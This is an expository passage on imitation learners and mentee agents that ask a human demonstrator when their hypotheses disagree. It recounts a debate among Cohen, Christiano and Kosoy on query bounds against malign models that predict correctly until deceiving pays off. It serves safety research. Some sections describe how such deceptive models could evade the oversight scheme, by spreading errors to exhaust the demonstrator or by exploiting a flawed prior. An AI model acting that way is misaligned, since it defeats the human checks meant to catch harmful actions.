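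The agent can still improve on its mentor with familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time for any value of $\beta$. Their results hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes or how often it asks the mentor.

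### Asking when models of the demonstrator disagree

In the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues, each hypothesis is a model of a human demonstrator. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

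Suppose one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the learner never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. A deceptive model can't add a harmful action, however large its weight, because when it disagrees with the true model, the learner asks the demonstrator, and the answer counts against the deceptive model. This holds even if the deceptive model predicts perfectly for years before it first predicts a harmful action, since the learner asks when the models disagree.

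But the true model must stay plausible, so $\alpha$ has to be small. A commenter on the announcement imagines ten billion equally probable models. All of them copy the demonstrator until the demonstrator is distracted, and then every model except the true one recommends killing the demonstrator. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the learner considers only 10,000 models, and the true one is almost certainly not among them, so the learner acts without asking. With $\alpha$ below $10^{-10}$, it considers all of them and asks before acting.

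In general, the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. The cost of a small $\alpha$ appears in the bound on questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

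The learner may keep asking forever, but less and less often. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the bound grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$ as $w$ shrinks. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on $w$ disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

Their toy example needed far fewer questions than the bound allows. The learner recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. It chooses among 531,441 models of the demonstrator, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, or one for every 25 recommendations, and no client quit. If the models have equal prior weights, the bound for this example is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ questions.

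Another theorem limits the probability of events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted, but it is also weak over finite periods. With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, it gives a useful bound for the first thousand steps only on events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$, which in practice means things the demonstrator would never do.

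The table compares the four methods, assuming that the true hypothesis stays among those the agent considers.

| Method | Forbidding hypothesis | Lure into a trap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Has a veto until the advisor takes the action | Fails | Needs a finite class and a reliable advisor |
| Mentee | Holds if its weight is large, until the mentor takes the action | Works if its weight is large | Its own actions may be fatal |
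| Pessimistic agent | Has a veto until the mentor takes the action | Fails if $\beta$ is high enough | Avoids new actions, even good ones |
| Imitation learner | Causes a question | Causes a question | Aims only to match the demonstrator |

### How many questions are necessary?

In the discussion of the announcement, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a hard case with $N$ models and $N$ decisions. Some of the models disagree on every decision, and the learner can't tell the decisions apart, so it has to ask about all of them. If the models are equally probable at first, the true model has weight $w = 1/N$ and the learner asks $1/w$ questions. Christiano expected $w$ to be below $2^{-10^{14}}$ in practice, so the learner would have to ask more than $2^{10^{14}}$ questions, which is infeasible.

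Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it unrealistic as a description of the whole learning process. In Christiano's case, the demonstrator's answers eliminate false models only slowly. Early on, though, most false models predict badly, so each answer should eliminate a large share of them. If every answer halved their weight, 50 answers would reduce it by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Elimination would slow only once the remaining false models all predicted well and erred on rare occasions. The number of questions asked after that would depend on how probable these models are compared with the true one.

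Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for two actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic models. The true model has prior weight at least $\delta$, and the learner discards all models below that weight. The malign models have total weight at most $\varepsilon$. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving models that predict 0 and 1.

1. If $m_0 > m_1 + \varepsilon$, or no surviving model predicts 1, output 0.
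2. If $m_1 > m_0 + \varepsilon$, or no surviving model predicts 0, output 1.
3. Otherwise, ask.

When one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$, the result would be the same without the malign models. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without malign models is safe, and that asking never makes a safe predictor unsafe.

The learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal or the remaining weight is small. While the surviving weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each answer eliminates about half of it, which takes roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least $\delta$, and only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ such models are left. The total is roughly

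$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 2^{-50}$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, this comes to a little over 1,000 questions, whereas $1/\delta$ is about $10^{15}$. The ratio in the second term also limits how often a Thompson sampling agent draws a deceptive hypothesis.

Christiano accepted that this resolved the problem for deterministic demonstrators. For random demonstrators, he expected the number of questions to be about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$, or about a million in the example, because a malign model could shift the probabilities only slightly. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend so easily to random demonstrators, since small probabilities of error can add up to infinity even as they shrink to zero.

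### How large is the ratio?

The remaining disagreement was about the size of $\varepsilon/\delta$. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. If the true model takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if a malign one needed 100 fewer bits. That is a tiny relative difference in length, but it corresponds to a ratio of about $2^{100}$, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the ratio.

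Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to compute the right answer and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the right answer should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it, just as a compressed file is smaller than its contents.

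The malign models they had in mind include programs that simulate a universe with intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants work out what the learner will observe and predict it correctly until a false prediction serves their own goals. Kosoy first argued that a very large ratio would mean we probably live in such a simulation ourselves, which would be a bigger problem than the learner, but later withdrew the argument.

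Kosoy then proposed a different prior. A program needs a model of physics and "bridge rules" that locate the observer in it to predict observations. A simulation may have an advantage because its inhabitants can single out the observers who matter to them, which makes the bridge rules shorter. Kosoy would therefore judge physics by its simplicity but bridge rules by how easy they are to compute. Kosoy thought most remaining flaws in the prior would affect $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in similar ways. Christiano worried that a malign model might be able to use any flaw the designers overlooked.

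Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether malign models would spread their errors over many occasions, which would require the learner to ask many questions. Cohen argued that no single model benefits from spreading them. Doing so helps malign models as a group by using up the demonstrator's time, but each model does better by erring at the moment that best serves its own goal. Christiano answered with a case of a billion competent malign models and a demonstrator who can answer only a billion questions. Unless the learner asks on each of the billion best occasions for harm, some model could use an occasion it missed.

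Comparing the predictions of all plausible hypotheses at every step also requires more computation. Christiano expects efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, as Thompson sampling does, and he estimates that the comparison could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by $\varepsilon/\delta$.
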